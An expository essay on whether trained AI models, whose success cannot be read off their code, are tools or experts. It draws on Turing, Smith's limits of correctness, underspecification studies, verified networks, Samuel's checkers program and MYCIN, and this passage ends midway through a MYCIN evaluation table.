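# Sophisticated tools and experts: AI systems whose success cannot be read off their programs

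## Background: written programs, trained models and unstructured inputs

A computer program is a list of instructions for a machine. For most of the history of computing, people wrote those instructions line by line, so a patient reader could work out what the machine would do and why its answers were right. For much of today's artificial intelligence (AI), engineers instead write a fairly short program, and an automatic procedure sets millions or billions of numbers by working through examples. Those numbers determine most of what the finished system does. The best-known systems made this way are large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They answer letters and summarise contracts, often well, but nobody can explain why a good answer is good by reading their code. Some people conclude that such a system is no longer just a sophisticated tool but something closer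 to an expert. Others think this conclusion misunderstands what the lack of an explanation shows.

### Two systems and a tax bill

An invented country has a simple income tax, and its revenue office offers a calculator with three numbered fields: wages in field 1, other income in field 2 and allowable expenses in field 3. The program adds the first two numbers, subtracts the third, subtracts a tax-free allowance of 12,000 and charges 20 per cent of whatever remains, or nothing if nothing remains. Someone who enters 30,000, 500 and 1,500 has 17,000 left to tax and owes 3,400, which anyone can check by hand.

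The same office also receives a letter from a woman who drove for a delivery firm until the spring and then helped in her sister's café, which paid her "when it could" and partly in meals. Since around the time of her father's funeral, she has let his flat to a friend at a low rent, and she has bought a new boiler for it. She asks whether she owes anything and whether she will be fined. An official pastes the letter into a language model, which produces a reply. According to the reply, the café money counts as wages, the meals may also count, and the boiler might be an expense to set against the rent. The reply also includes a request for the date when the letting began. A senior colleague reads it and finds nothing to correct.

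The calculator is a rule-based program, which means its behaviour follows from instructions that people wrote and can read. It also has a specification, a statement independent of the program that defines the correct output for each permitted input. Here, the specification comes from the tax law. If a programmer had typed 2 per cent instead of 20, anyone could prove the mistake from the statute.

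The language model is a trained model, which means that its behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the numbers that an automatic procedure adjusted using data. The letter is unstructured input, which has no fixed format and no closed list of what it can contain (photographs and conversations are other examples). A letter can mention a funeral, for which no form has a field. The law may well determine what this woman owes once somebody has established the facts, but no document sets out the correct reply to every letter a taxpayer might send.

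The two cases differ in both the kind of program and the kind of input, and these differences are easy to confuse. Engineers could train a model to do the calculator's sums from numbered fields. People have also tried to write rules for messy professional problems, most ambitiously in expert systems, which applied if-then rules taken from specialists.

### How training works

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, says that a trained model's behaviour comes from data instead of the hand-written instructions used in ordinary software. A neural network, the usual kind of trained model, passes data through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. When the model makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts these weights to improve its performance.

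Andrej Karpathy's guide *microgpt* (February 2026) shows the whole procedure in 200 lines of Python code, which train and run a very small language model. The version on a university course page, *DS 6042 · Lab 02* (2026), has 4,192 weights and is trained on 32,033 first names to predict the next letter of a name.

Before training, the weights are arbitrary, so after the first three letters of "Emma" the model gives roughly equal probability to each of 27 continuations (the 26 letters and a marker for where names begin and end). The program then measures the error as minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next letter, "a". The error is almost zero if that probability is near 1, and about 3.3 if it is 1/27. The program uses calculus to find, for each of the 4,192 weights, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and how steeply. It then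 shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. A weight w becomes w − η × ∂E/∂w, where E is the error and η is a small step size (Karpathy uses a refinement of this rule, Adam). The program then repeats the process with another name.

After 1,000 such steps the error is around 2.37, according to a passage from Karpathy's guide that a commenter copied into *Show HN*, a forum thread by b44. That corresponds to a typical probability of a little over 9 per cent for the correct letter, up from under 4 per cent. Nobody could do very well at this task, since "mar" might be the start of Mark, Mary or Maria.

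To use the finished model, the program runs a short loop, the inference code, without changing the weights. It feeds in the start marker, performs the multiplications and additions in each layer to get a probability for each letter, draws a letter according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats, producing plausible new names.

Someone who studies the 200 lines will learn exactly how the weights change and how the letters are produced, but almost nothing about names. If the same code is trained on a list of towns instead of first names, it produces strings that look like town names. The two models differ in the values of their 4,192 weights, which no person chose.

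Karpathy claims that his file contains the full algorithmic content of a language model and that everything else is efficiency. That seems fair for the core of the method, but it leaves out much of what makes commercial systems useful. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and recent improvements have come increasingly from later rounds of training and from extra computation during use. Developers also write instructions for their models in plain English, but the weights determine what a model does with them, and nobody has written down how to weigh a cheap letting against a new boiler.

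Petricek (2020), in *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, compares deep learning with ordinary programming using an idea from the physicist Percy Bridgman, for whom a concept amounts to the set of operations that people perform with it. Running a program is much the same in both cases, because a machine executes a sequence of instructions on some data. Building a program is plainly different, and so is understanding one, because a person can study ordinary code or ask whoever wrote it, but neither helps much with a deep network. Checking a program also differs. With enough labour, a mathematician can prove that an ordinary program meets its specification. For a network, the available proof shows only that the machine passes the numbers through the layers correctly, not that the advice about the café is right.

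Petricek concedes that large hand-written programs, such as the huge simulations used in particle physics, are also hard to understand, and suggests that size alone might make them a different kind of program. But a programmer wrote each line of such a program and, at least at the time, knew what it was for. An investigator would have to retrace the entire training process to account for a single weight in a deep network in the same way. The contrast is real, but readability comes in degrees, and a forty-year-old payroll system whose programmers are gone may be hard to read too.

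### A tool, or something more

The thesis is that the tax calculator is a tool because a person who reads its program can explain why it succeeds, and that the language model may be something more than a tool because reading its program is not enough to explain its success.

The thesis is appealing partly because we treat people in a similar way. We pay advisers for their judgement in cases where no one has managed to write that judgement down. Still, the thesis draws a positive conclusion about a system from our lack of an explanation. The main question is whether that lack reveals anything about the system or only about the limits of our current understanding.

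Müller, in *Philosophy of AI*, recalls a different distinction, drawn by the philosopher John Searle in 1980, between weak AI, in which the computer is "a very powerful tool" for studying the mind, and strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. Searle's distinction depends on whether the understanding is real or merely simulated, not on whether anyone can read the program. A person could accept everything above about weights and letters and still hold, in Searle's terms, that the language model is only a powerful tool.

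"Something more" is also vague, because it conflates three things that people attribute to a human adviser. Expertise is superior competence in a domain, though accounts differ on whether competence is enough. Understanding is a grasp of what the letter means and why the advice fits it. Responsibility concerns who must answer for the advice if the woman does get a fine.

We expect a good tax adviser to have expertise, understanding and responsibility for the advice, but a person can have one of these attributes without another. A retired inspector keeps her expertise but is not responsible for a return she never saw. A café owner who signs her own return is responsible for it, though she may not understand half of it. A bright trainee can follow every step of an explanation and still do worse than an experienced adviser. Showing that a trained model has one of these attributes is therefore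 not enough to show that it has another. Whether anyone should rely on a system whose workings nobody can follow is a separate question.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The dispute is older than electronic computers. In the 1840s the English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote a set of notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She worked out how it could calculate the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence important in mathematical analysis, and found that twenty-five instruction cards would be enough no matter how far the calculation went. Anyone who follows the cards can see why the results are correct. Working from examples like this, Lovelace denied that the engine could originate anything: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." Later writers restated this more strongly, claiming that a machine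 can do only what we know how to order it to do.

The physicist Douglas Hartree quoted her words in 1949 and added that they did not rule out electronic equipment that could learn. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, agreed with him. He thought Lovelace had no evidence that machines could learn, but that this did not show they couldn't. The Analytical Engine was universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed, and the right program, it could mimic any machine that moves between distinct states. If some such machine could learn, the Analytical Engine could have done so too.

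In his best-known answer, Turing rejected the complaint that a machine can never take us by surprise, reporting that machines surprised him "with great frequency". He explained that he was surprised because he calculated hastily and got his expectations wrong. This shows that having a set of rules is different from knowing all their consequences, which Turing accused philosophers and mathematicians of forgetting. But it doesn't distinguish tools from experts, because the tax calculator could surprise a careless taxpayer in the same way.

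It is also not enough that an onlooker cannot predict the outputs. Turing set up a small program on the Manchester computer that replied to one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn from the replies how it would respond to untried numbers. Yet anyone who had the program could work out each answer.

Turing's discussion of learning machines bears much more directly on language models. He guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to do well in a typed conversation. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate about sixty people would have to work for fifty years without throwing anything away. He proposed instead to write a simple program resembling a child's mind and then educate it. He had tried this with one such machine and taught it a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for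 the experiment to count as a real success.

Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict its behaviour. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer aims at a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing thought this difference made Lovelace's dictum look strange. He also addressed the apparent paradox that a machine can learn even though its rules should describe it completely and so never change. He answered that the basic rules stay fixed and learning changes only lesser rules, which are valid temporarily. Karpathy's miniature is similar, since its 200 lines of code stay fixed while its 4,192 weights change.

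Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, also identifies learning as the break with Turing's earlier work. The machine in Turing's 1936 paper needed a fixed table of instructions for each task, whereas his 1950 machine could take on new tasks by changing its own structure through experience. Gonçalves recounts that around 1951 Turing added that arranging a machine's experiences to build it into a form intended in advance would be a gross form of cheating, almost as bad as hiding a man inside. This comes close to the modern thesis, because it implies that a machine deserves no credit for a success its makers specified beforehand.

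Another passage from Turing explains why letters are so much harder to handle than numbered fields. Turing accepted that nobody can write rules of conduct for every eventuality. For example, a driver may know what to do at a red light and at a green one, but not at a signal showing both. He denied that this made people different in kind from machines. A rule of conduct is a precept that someone can consciously follow, whereas a law of behaviour is a regularity in how a body behaves, whether or not the person knows about it. A system could lack rules of conduct and still obey laws of behaviour completely. This describes a trained model fairly well. Its arithmetic determines what it does at every step, but no one has a list of precepts for answering taxpayers that would explain the result.

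Turing did not, however, treat the teacher's ignorance as proof of intelligence. He remarked that most of the programs we can put into a machine make it do something that we cannot make sense of or that looks completely random. Obscure behaviour is therefore easy to produce, but behaviour that is regularly correct despite its obscure origins would need explaining.

For decades many researchers took a different route. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which made the term "artificial intelligence" popular, was based on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. People would write the description first, much as they had with Lovelace's cards. Müller writes that machine learning improved greatly in about 2015, when researchers had enough computing power and data to train deep networks well, and that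 it is now the standard method in AI.

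## When a program settles whether a system succeeds

The claim that a program determines what a computer does can mean four things, and all four are true of the revenue office's tax calculator. First, the program fixes each output, so the same three numbers always produce the same bill. Second, a reader can predict the output by working through the program with a pencil. Third, the program explains why the output is right, because every step corresponds to a provision of the tax law. Fourth, the program guarantees success on every permitted input. One short argument covers all possible incomes, so nobody has to test each one.

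Other systems manage some of these and not others.

| | Fixes each output | Lets a reader predict it | Explains why it is right | Guarantees success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculator | Yes | Yes, by hand | Yes, from the tax law | Yes, for all numbers the form allows |
| Verified compiler | Yes | Only with great labour | Yes, through its proof | Yes, relative to formal definitions of two languages |
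| Language model | Yes, given the weights, the random draws and the order of the sums | Only by doing the same sums | No | No |

A compiler translates human-written code into instructions a machine can run. CompCert, a compiler for the C language that Xavier Leroy and colleagues built in France, comes with a computer-checked proof that if the original program has a well-defined meaning and CompCert produces a translation, the translation behaves as the original allows. Nobody could say offhand what CompCert will produce from a hundred thousand lines of C, but the proof applies whatever the output is. In 2011 a team at the University of Utah tested compilers with millions of randomly generated programs and found errors in every compiler they tried, including a few in CompCert that were outside what the proof covered.

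The language model gets a "yes" in the table even though its replies depend on random draws, because engineers can record the draws and repeat them to get the same reply. Computers also round their numbers, so adding the same figures in a different order can change the total slightly. A busy commercial service may change the order from one moment to the next, but engineers can control that too. They can't, however, work out from the code what the model will reply to the woman with the café job. Someone who has used the model for months might guess that the reply will be polite and will ask for a date, but that guess comes from watching the outputs.

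*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder 2026) collects several philosophers' definitions of opacity, two of which separate prediction from explanation quite well. Paul Humphreys calls a computer simulation opaque when most of its steps can't be directly inspected and checked. Eric Winsberg, writing about climate models, worries instead that the people who build a model may not fully understand which of its features account for its successes and failures. When CompCert compiles a long program, it is opaque in Humphreys's sense, since nobody follows all the steps, but not in Winsberg's. A language model is opaque in both senses, and Winsberg's is the one that matters for the thesis about tools and experts.

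### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The people who met to assess the threat didn't believe the report, partly because the system was new and partly because Khrushchev was in New York. Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof that the warning program was correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

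Smith's reason is that a program deals with the world only through a model, which includes only the things its designers thought relevant. A drug-dosing program may take account of a patient's weight and ignore her taste in music. The Thule designers' model left out lunar echoes. To prove a program correct, a mathematician compares it with a specification, but people write the specification in terms of the same model. The proof therefore shows that two descriptions agree, and Smith wants computer scientists to call it a proof of "relative consistency" rather than correctness. It does not cover how the model relates to the world, and Smith thought nobody had a theory of that relation.

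He gives the example of a specification that asks for two numbers, A and B, whose product is a given number C. A programmer writes a program, proves that it meets the specification and tries it on 14, hoping for 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. She amends the specification to exclude 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. Both programs meet their specifications without doing what she wanted.

On this view, whether an output is correct depends on something outside the machine. The calculator's answer of 3,400 is right only if the taxpayer earned those wages and the legal tax rate is 20 per cent. If parliament raises the rate in April, the same program will start giving wrong answers.

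Ladkin, a critic of the paper, calls Smith's conclusion about verification drastic, and for some programs it does seem to go too far. A program that finds greatest common divisors, such as 6 for 12 and 18, succeeds if it meets its specification, because the specification states the mathematical relation that people want from it. Smith allows for this. He treats mathematics as a special case because its subject matter is abstract structures, and he says that warehouse inventories and flight paths into airports are also fairly orderly. Negotiations and teaching are much less so. Smith wrote that telephone companies could model connections and even patterns of use, but that it would be impossible to model what people say to each other on the telephone. Language models are, loosely speaking, models of that kind of content, although nobody wrote those models out by hand.

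Engineers who study accidents hold a similar view. In a column that egdaylight quotes, the safety specialist Nancy Leveson says that virtually all accidents involving software begin with unsafe requirements, that is, with what people asked the software to do.

Smith's argument rules out one simple version of the thesis, that a tool is a system whose program guarantees success in the world. The Thule computers ran written programs, and no program guarantees success by itself. Smith also points out that people usually accept a program because it has worked for a good while where they need it, not because of a proof.

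Thule still differs from the taxpayer's letter. After the moon caused trouble, engineers could identify the failed assumption in the specification and correct it. The difference is limited, though, because even the specification of a household appliance leaves a great deal out. Smith imagines a contract for refrigerators that sets the temperature, price and volume but doesn't rule out a cold plastic bag, or a refrigerator that flings projectiles when someone opens the door. People fill such gaps with common sense. They have few gaps to fill for the calculator, but must rely almost entirely on common sense and professional judgement for the letter.

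### The argument for underdetermined success

The thesis now has a more exact form. A system has underdetermined success if its success does not follow from the readable program text, even though the computation fixes every output. The argument that language models are like this has four premises:

1. The part of a language model that people can read is its code, which consists of the program that runs it and the recipe that trained it.
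2. The program that runs it, with other weights loaded, succeeds at other things or at nothing.
3. The same training recipe, started from another random seed, can produce a model that does equally well on tests and behaves differently in use.
4. Whether a reply is right depends on facts and standards outside the machine, and for letters nobody has a specification that captures them.

If all four are true, a person could read every line of the code and still not know whether the system gives good advice.

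Karpathy's miniature, with its first names and town names, illustrates the premise that the same program does different things when other weights are loaded. This alone proves very little, since even an ordinary spreadsheet program does different things with different spreadsheets.

The claim about random seeds is more surprising and needs evidence. A seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, which sets things like a model's initial weights and the order of its training examples. Engineers normally give it no thought. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do about equally well on fresh data of the same kind as the training data. Nothing in the procedure favors one of these models over the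 others, so incidental details such as the seed determine which one it returns.

The simplest example contains no neural network. In a standard model of an epidemic, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so data from the first weeks determine only that difference. Suppose it is 0.1 a day. Then β could be 0.2 with D = 10, since 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, or β could be 0.6 with D = 2, since 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

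The two possibilities fit the early data equally well but lead to very different epidemics. In this model the largest share of the population infected at one time is 1 − (1 + ln r)/r, where r = β × D. In the first case r is 2 and the peak is about 15 per cent, or some 153,000 people in a city of a million. In the second r is 1.2 and the peak is about 1.5 per cent, or fewer than 15,000 people. D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early data and got forecasts whose peaks differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the value of D at which the fitting procedure started.

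Anyone can read this epidemic model, which has two adjustable numbers with plain meanings. It is still underspecified, because the data and the recipe don't determine everything the user needs to know. A model can therefore be underspecified without being opaque.

The gap is harder to see in large networks. The same team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, and changed only the seed. On the standard test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard photographs barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

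Any two copies gave different answers for about 16 per cent of the ordinary photographs, even though their totals were almost equal. On ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions, two copies disagreed about half the time. Copies of a larger network that had first learned from a much bigger collection of images were more accurate and disagreed less, but they still disagreed on 6 per cent of the ordinary photographs and 25 per cent of ObjectNet.

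For language, the team trained BERT, a model with 340 million weights, five times with different seeds. They then gave each version 20 separate rounds of further training for particular tasks, one of which was to decide which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. All 100 resulting models got between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent right. The researchers then used sentences in which the grammar settles the answer but a stereotype might interfere, and measured how far each model's choices shifted with the gender of the pronoun. They compared these shifts with the proportion of women in each profession. The correlation was 0.26 for one model and 0.51 for another, and accuracy on the main task barely predicted this correlation.

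The medical results are more mixed. Ten versions of a model that detects eye disease in retinal photographs varied more in performance on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). The accuracy of different versions of a model that classifies skin conditions also varied by skin type, but the variation seemed larger than sampling noise would produce for only one of the four types analysed. The researchers call that analysis exploratory.

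These networks are small by present standards, and each performed a narrow task. A comparable experiment on a leading language model would require training it many times, at hundreds of millions of dollars per run. So the evidence supports the general premise about seeds but doesn't show how large the effect is in the systems people now use to write letters.

The same figures also limit the argument. Fifty copies scored within a few tenths of a percentage point of one another on the standard test, so the recipe and the data do determine one kind of success very precisely, namely average accuracy on familiar material. An engineer who had seen 49 of the scores could have predicted the fiftieth, but she would have extrapolated from those scores rather than read the recipe.

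The differences between copies don't suggest hidden expertise either. If two models get the same score but one relies much more on stereotypes, its score overstates how well it has learned the task. A score can also change with the harness, the software that supplies a model's tools and instructions. These are reasons to test a system under the conditions in which people will use it.

### Are the weights part of the program?

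An obvious objection to the premise that people can't read a system's success off its program is that the program fails to settle the outcome only if the weights are left out of it. The weights are a file that the machine processes along with the code, and the two together determine the result.

The objection is right that the complete program determines each reply if it includes the weights, the random draws and the order in which the sums are done. Including the weights also answers the argument from loading other weights, because a program with different weights is a different program. The remaining question is whether anyone could read the system's success off a program that includes them.

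A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 140 gigabytes. A book of plain text is about one megabyte, so the weights take up as much space as 140,000 books. Reading that much at one book a day would take about 384 years. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them.

A table of the tax due on every possible combination of wages and expenses would be readable even at 140,000 volumes, because each line could be checked separately. A taxpayer could open the right volume, find her line and compare it with the statute. The 4,192 weights in Karpathy's miniature would fit on about a dozen printed pages, but a person could read them all in an afternoon without learning anything about first names. A single weight has no meaning that a reader could check, because its effect depends on the others.

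One reason for this, according to *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, is that the number of routes data can take through a network grows exponentially with the number of layers. A network with ten layers of 100 units each, all connected to the next layer, has 100^10 routes from the first layer to the last, or a hundred billion billion. Ordinary programs can also have many dependencies, but adding a component does not multiply their number in this way.

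Kathleen Creel, whose work Doboszewski and Elder summarise, distinguishes between knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing how it ran on a particular machine with particular data. Someone with the code, the weights and a complete log of the run could know a great deal about the last two and still have no idea how the system as a whole produces sound advice on boilers. A readable description would have to explain this, so 140 gigabytes of numbers don't count as one.

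The argument for underdetermined success still holds after the objection, but in a weaker form. It supports only the claim that success does not follow from anything people can currently read, not that success is independent of the program in the full sense of the word. What people can read depends on them as well as on the system, and it could change. Researchers have already traced circuits, small groups of units with recognisable functions, inside some networks. If somebody published a complete and readable account of a language model next year, the model's replies would not change, so it would be very strange to say that publication had turned it from an expert into a tool.

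### Unpredictable systems without skill, and a provable network

The thesis is also in trouble if simple, readable programs turn out to be unpredictable or to have underdetermined success. Some do.

SHA-256 is a cryptographic hash function, a procedure that turns a file of almost any length into a short string, in this case 256 binary digits. Its instructions are public and take up a few pages, and a patient person could carry them out by hand. But adding one comma to a letter changes about half of the 256 digits, and no one knows how to tell which ones without doing the calculation. This unpredictability is deliberate, but it doesn't make the function good at answering questions about anything.

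SHA-256 does succeed at security. People rely on it because cryptographers have attacked it for years without success, and nobody has found two files that give the same string. Such pairs must exist, since there are more possible files than strings, and no mathematician has proved that finding one is hard. The program is short, yet its most important success does not follow from any argument that people can give from its text. Nobody would call SHA-256 an expert, so success that cannot be read off a program is not enough for expertise.

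A cellular automaton is even simpler. It is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1, and a rule for producing the next row. In Rule 30, a new cell is 1 if the cell above and to the left is 1 and the other two above are both 0, or if the cell above and to the left is 0 and at least one of the other two is 1. From a single 1 on an otherwise empty row, the next rows are 111, then 11001, then 1101111, then 110010001. The column through the starting cell begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continues without any obvious pattern. In 2019 Stephen Wolfram, who had studied the rule since the early 1980s, offered a prize for settling whether the column ever starts to repeat. A child can apply Rule 30, yet its long-run result had baffled mathematicians for over three decades. Rule 30 also has nothing to get right or wrong, so the question of skill doesn't arise.

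Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match, is a harder case because it was good at something. People wrote its rules. It looked ahead through possible moves and replies, scored the resulting positions by features such as material and king safety, and chose the move that led to the best score it could force. It could examine about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes, a typical allowance for a move. A person checking one position a second, nonstop, would need more than eleven centuries to get through that many. So its makers could not foresee its moves, and none of them could have played so well.

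A reader of Deep Blue's rules can see roughly why it played well, because a player that looks a long way ahead and judges positions sensibly will tend to find strong moves. But the reader cannot predict the particular moves. The rules did not guarantee victory either, since Kasparov had beaten an earlier version in 1996 that worked on much the same principles. IBM had to play another match to find out whether the new version was good enough. Even when a system's rules are written down, people may learn how well it succeeds only by trying it.

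Researchers have proved how some trained networks will behave across a range of situations. Engineers working on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, had a table of recommended manoeuvres that took up about two gigabytes, too much for the equipment on board, so they trained 45 small networks to imitate it. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, then at Stanford, proved several properties of these networks. One, proved for nearly all of them, is that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed, the network will never report that there is no conflict.

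An invented network with two units shows how such a proof works. Each unit passes on a number if it is positive and otherwise passes on zero. For an input x, the network's output is 2 × max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x − 3). If x is at most 1, the output is 0. If x is between 1 and 3, the output is 2x − 2, which can't be negative. If x is above 3, the output is x + 1. So the output is never negative for any of the infinitely many possible inputs, and a person can prove this without knowing what the 2 or the 3 is for. The collision networks have 300 such units each, which could in principle mean 2^300 cases. Katz and colleagues wrote a program that can rule out enormous numbers of them at once.

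The proof guarantees that the trained network won't give a certain kind of bad advice, but it doesn't make it any easier to say what any single weight contributes. The researchers also found an input for which one of the networks violated a property they had hoped to prove, so the method can find faults as well as rule them out. Smith's warning still applies, because the proof does not show that the radar measures the distance correctly.

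The proof was possible because each network receives five numbers, which describe distance, angles and speeds, and an engineer can use them to define what must never happen. No one has found a comparable way to define what makes a reply to a taxpayer misleading. Whether a system's behaviour can be guaranteed seems to depend at least as much on whether someone can write the specification as on whether the system learned that behaviour.

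### Wiener and Samuel on what a machine can add

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in *Science* in May 1960. Wiener (1960) attacks the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone put into it. He argues that "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this makes them both effective and dangerous.

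Wiener's main evidence came from machines that played checkers. The simplest kind scored every possible move, using fixed numerical weights for features such as pieces gained and freedom of movement. A human opponent would find it rigid. A learning machine also kept a record of past games. From time to time it stopped playing, worked out which weights would have best fitted the won games, and used those from then on. He reports that after 10 to 20 hours the machine could clearly beat the person who had programmed it. It remained clumsy near the end of a game, because it used the same strategy when the board was nearly empty as when it was full.

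He wrote that people might well be able, in principle, to understand the elements of any machine's behaviour sooner or later. But he worried that this understanding might come long after the machine had finished its task. He gives the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner could go bankrupt before finding out that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

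Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote the best-known draughts program of this kind. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* reports that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours to play better than the program's author. It started with the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that people thought relevant. The list did not specify how much each feature mattered or whether it was good or bad.

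Arthur Samuel disagreed with Wiener, even though he had written such a program himself. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces parts of the reply he published in *Science* that September. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary intentions that follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. In his view, anyone who thought otherwise had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

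Samuel and Wiener disagreed less about the machinery than their language suggests. Samuel argued that the program fixes what the machine does, which Wiener never denied. Wiener denied that the programmer can predict the machine's play or understand it in time to intervene, and Samuel's own results support Wiener on prediction. They disagreed more seriously about the danger, and Samuel did not change his mind about that. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) praises an earlier paper of Wiener's as level-headed and contrasts it with later ones such as the 1960 article, partly because in the earlier paper Wiener saw no great harm in the development of computers.

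Wiener's example is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because a program that beats its programmer has achieved something modest if the programmer is not a strong player. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the program's fame rests largely on a single win in a publicised match against Robert Nealey in 1962. People exaggerated the achievement over the years, until many wrongly thought draughts was a solved game.

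Samuel's phrase about subsidiary intentions fits his own program rather well. He had supplied the list of features, so every number the machine adjusted was the weight of a feature he understood. After the machine had practiced for a night, he could look at the list and see which features it now weighted more and which less. The program was still largely readable after it had learned, so learning alone does not make a program opaque.

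The numbers in a language model are not labelled, and its developers did not list what matters in a letter about a café and a boiler. They intended the model to give good replies, but that does not mean they intended everything that followed from training it to do so, just as a driving instructor does not intend every correct turn her former pupils make.

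## What written rules achieved and where they failed

In the 1970s and 1980s, the builders of expert systems interviewed professionals who handled difficult cases and tried to list what mattered in those cases as if-then rules. Anyone can read these rules, so according to the thesis about tools and experts, an expert system is a tool however well it performs, and the best-documented one performed very well.

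MYCIN advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. A team at Stanford University began work on it in the early 1970s. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the team's 1984 book, describes its two main parts: a knowledge base of medical rules and an inference engine, which is a general procedure for finding and applying the relevant rules. The team later removed the medical rules and used the same engine for other subjects, including tax advice, much as Karpathy's code runs with other weights.

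### One rule, from the laboratory to the prescription

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) reproduces part of a MYCIN consultation about bacteria in a patient's blood. MYCIN works backwards from a goal, in this case identifying the organism. One rule for identifying it depends on the organism's family, so finding the family becomes a goal too. MYCIN can do this with rule 037, which has four conditions: the organism is gram-negative (it doesn't hold a violet laboratory dye), it is rod-shaped, it can grow with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch it in hospital. If all four hold, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. Earlier steps had settled the first three conditions, so MYCIN next asked the doctor whether the patient had caught the organism in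 hospital.

She could answer the question or type WHY. MYCIN would then print rule 037 in English, separating the conditions it had already established from the one still open. A second WHY brought up the rule one level higher, which used the family to identify the organism. She could also type HOW to see how MYCIN had established a condition. For the oxygen condition, it printed the number of another rule and its certainty, 0.8. For the dye condition, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question she had answered.

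The 0.8 in rule 037 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly the conditions support the conclusion if they are definitely true. MYCIN multiplied it by the certainty of the weakest condition. If the doctor was sure of her answers, the weakest condition was the one about oxygen, with a certainty of 0.8, so the family got 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If another rule supported the same family at 0.4, it closed 40 per cent of the gap between 0.64 and 1, giving 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.784. After trying all the relevant rules, MYCIN kept the organisms with enough support and looked for drugs that would cover them. It took allergies into account and calculated doses from the patient's weight and kidney function.

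These rules are heuristics, which often work but are not guaranteed to. The Stanford team's example is opening a safe with three dials. Trying every combination is certain to work eventually, while listening for the tumblers is much quicker but may fail. So nobody could prove MYCIN's advice correct, even though people could inspect every step.

The numbers were also less clear than they look. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the same book, concedes that a certainty factor combined how likely an organism was with how dangerous it would be to leave it untreated. Separating the two would have required more precision than the specialists were willing or able to give.

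### How MYCIN did against specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors on ten cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked difficult cases from a county hospital's records. Eight people at Stanford wrote prescriptions from detailed summaries of the cases: five infectious-disease specialists on the faculty, a research fellow in the field, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student. They could consult textbooks and take as long as they liked. With MYCIN's recommendation and the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions for each case.

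Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on meningitis, judged the 100 prescriptions, presented in random order and in a standard format. They did not know that one of the prescribers was a program.

| Prescriber | "Acceptable" ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which at least five of the eight judges accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable cause |
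|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

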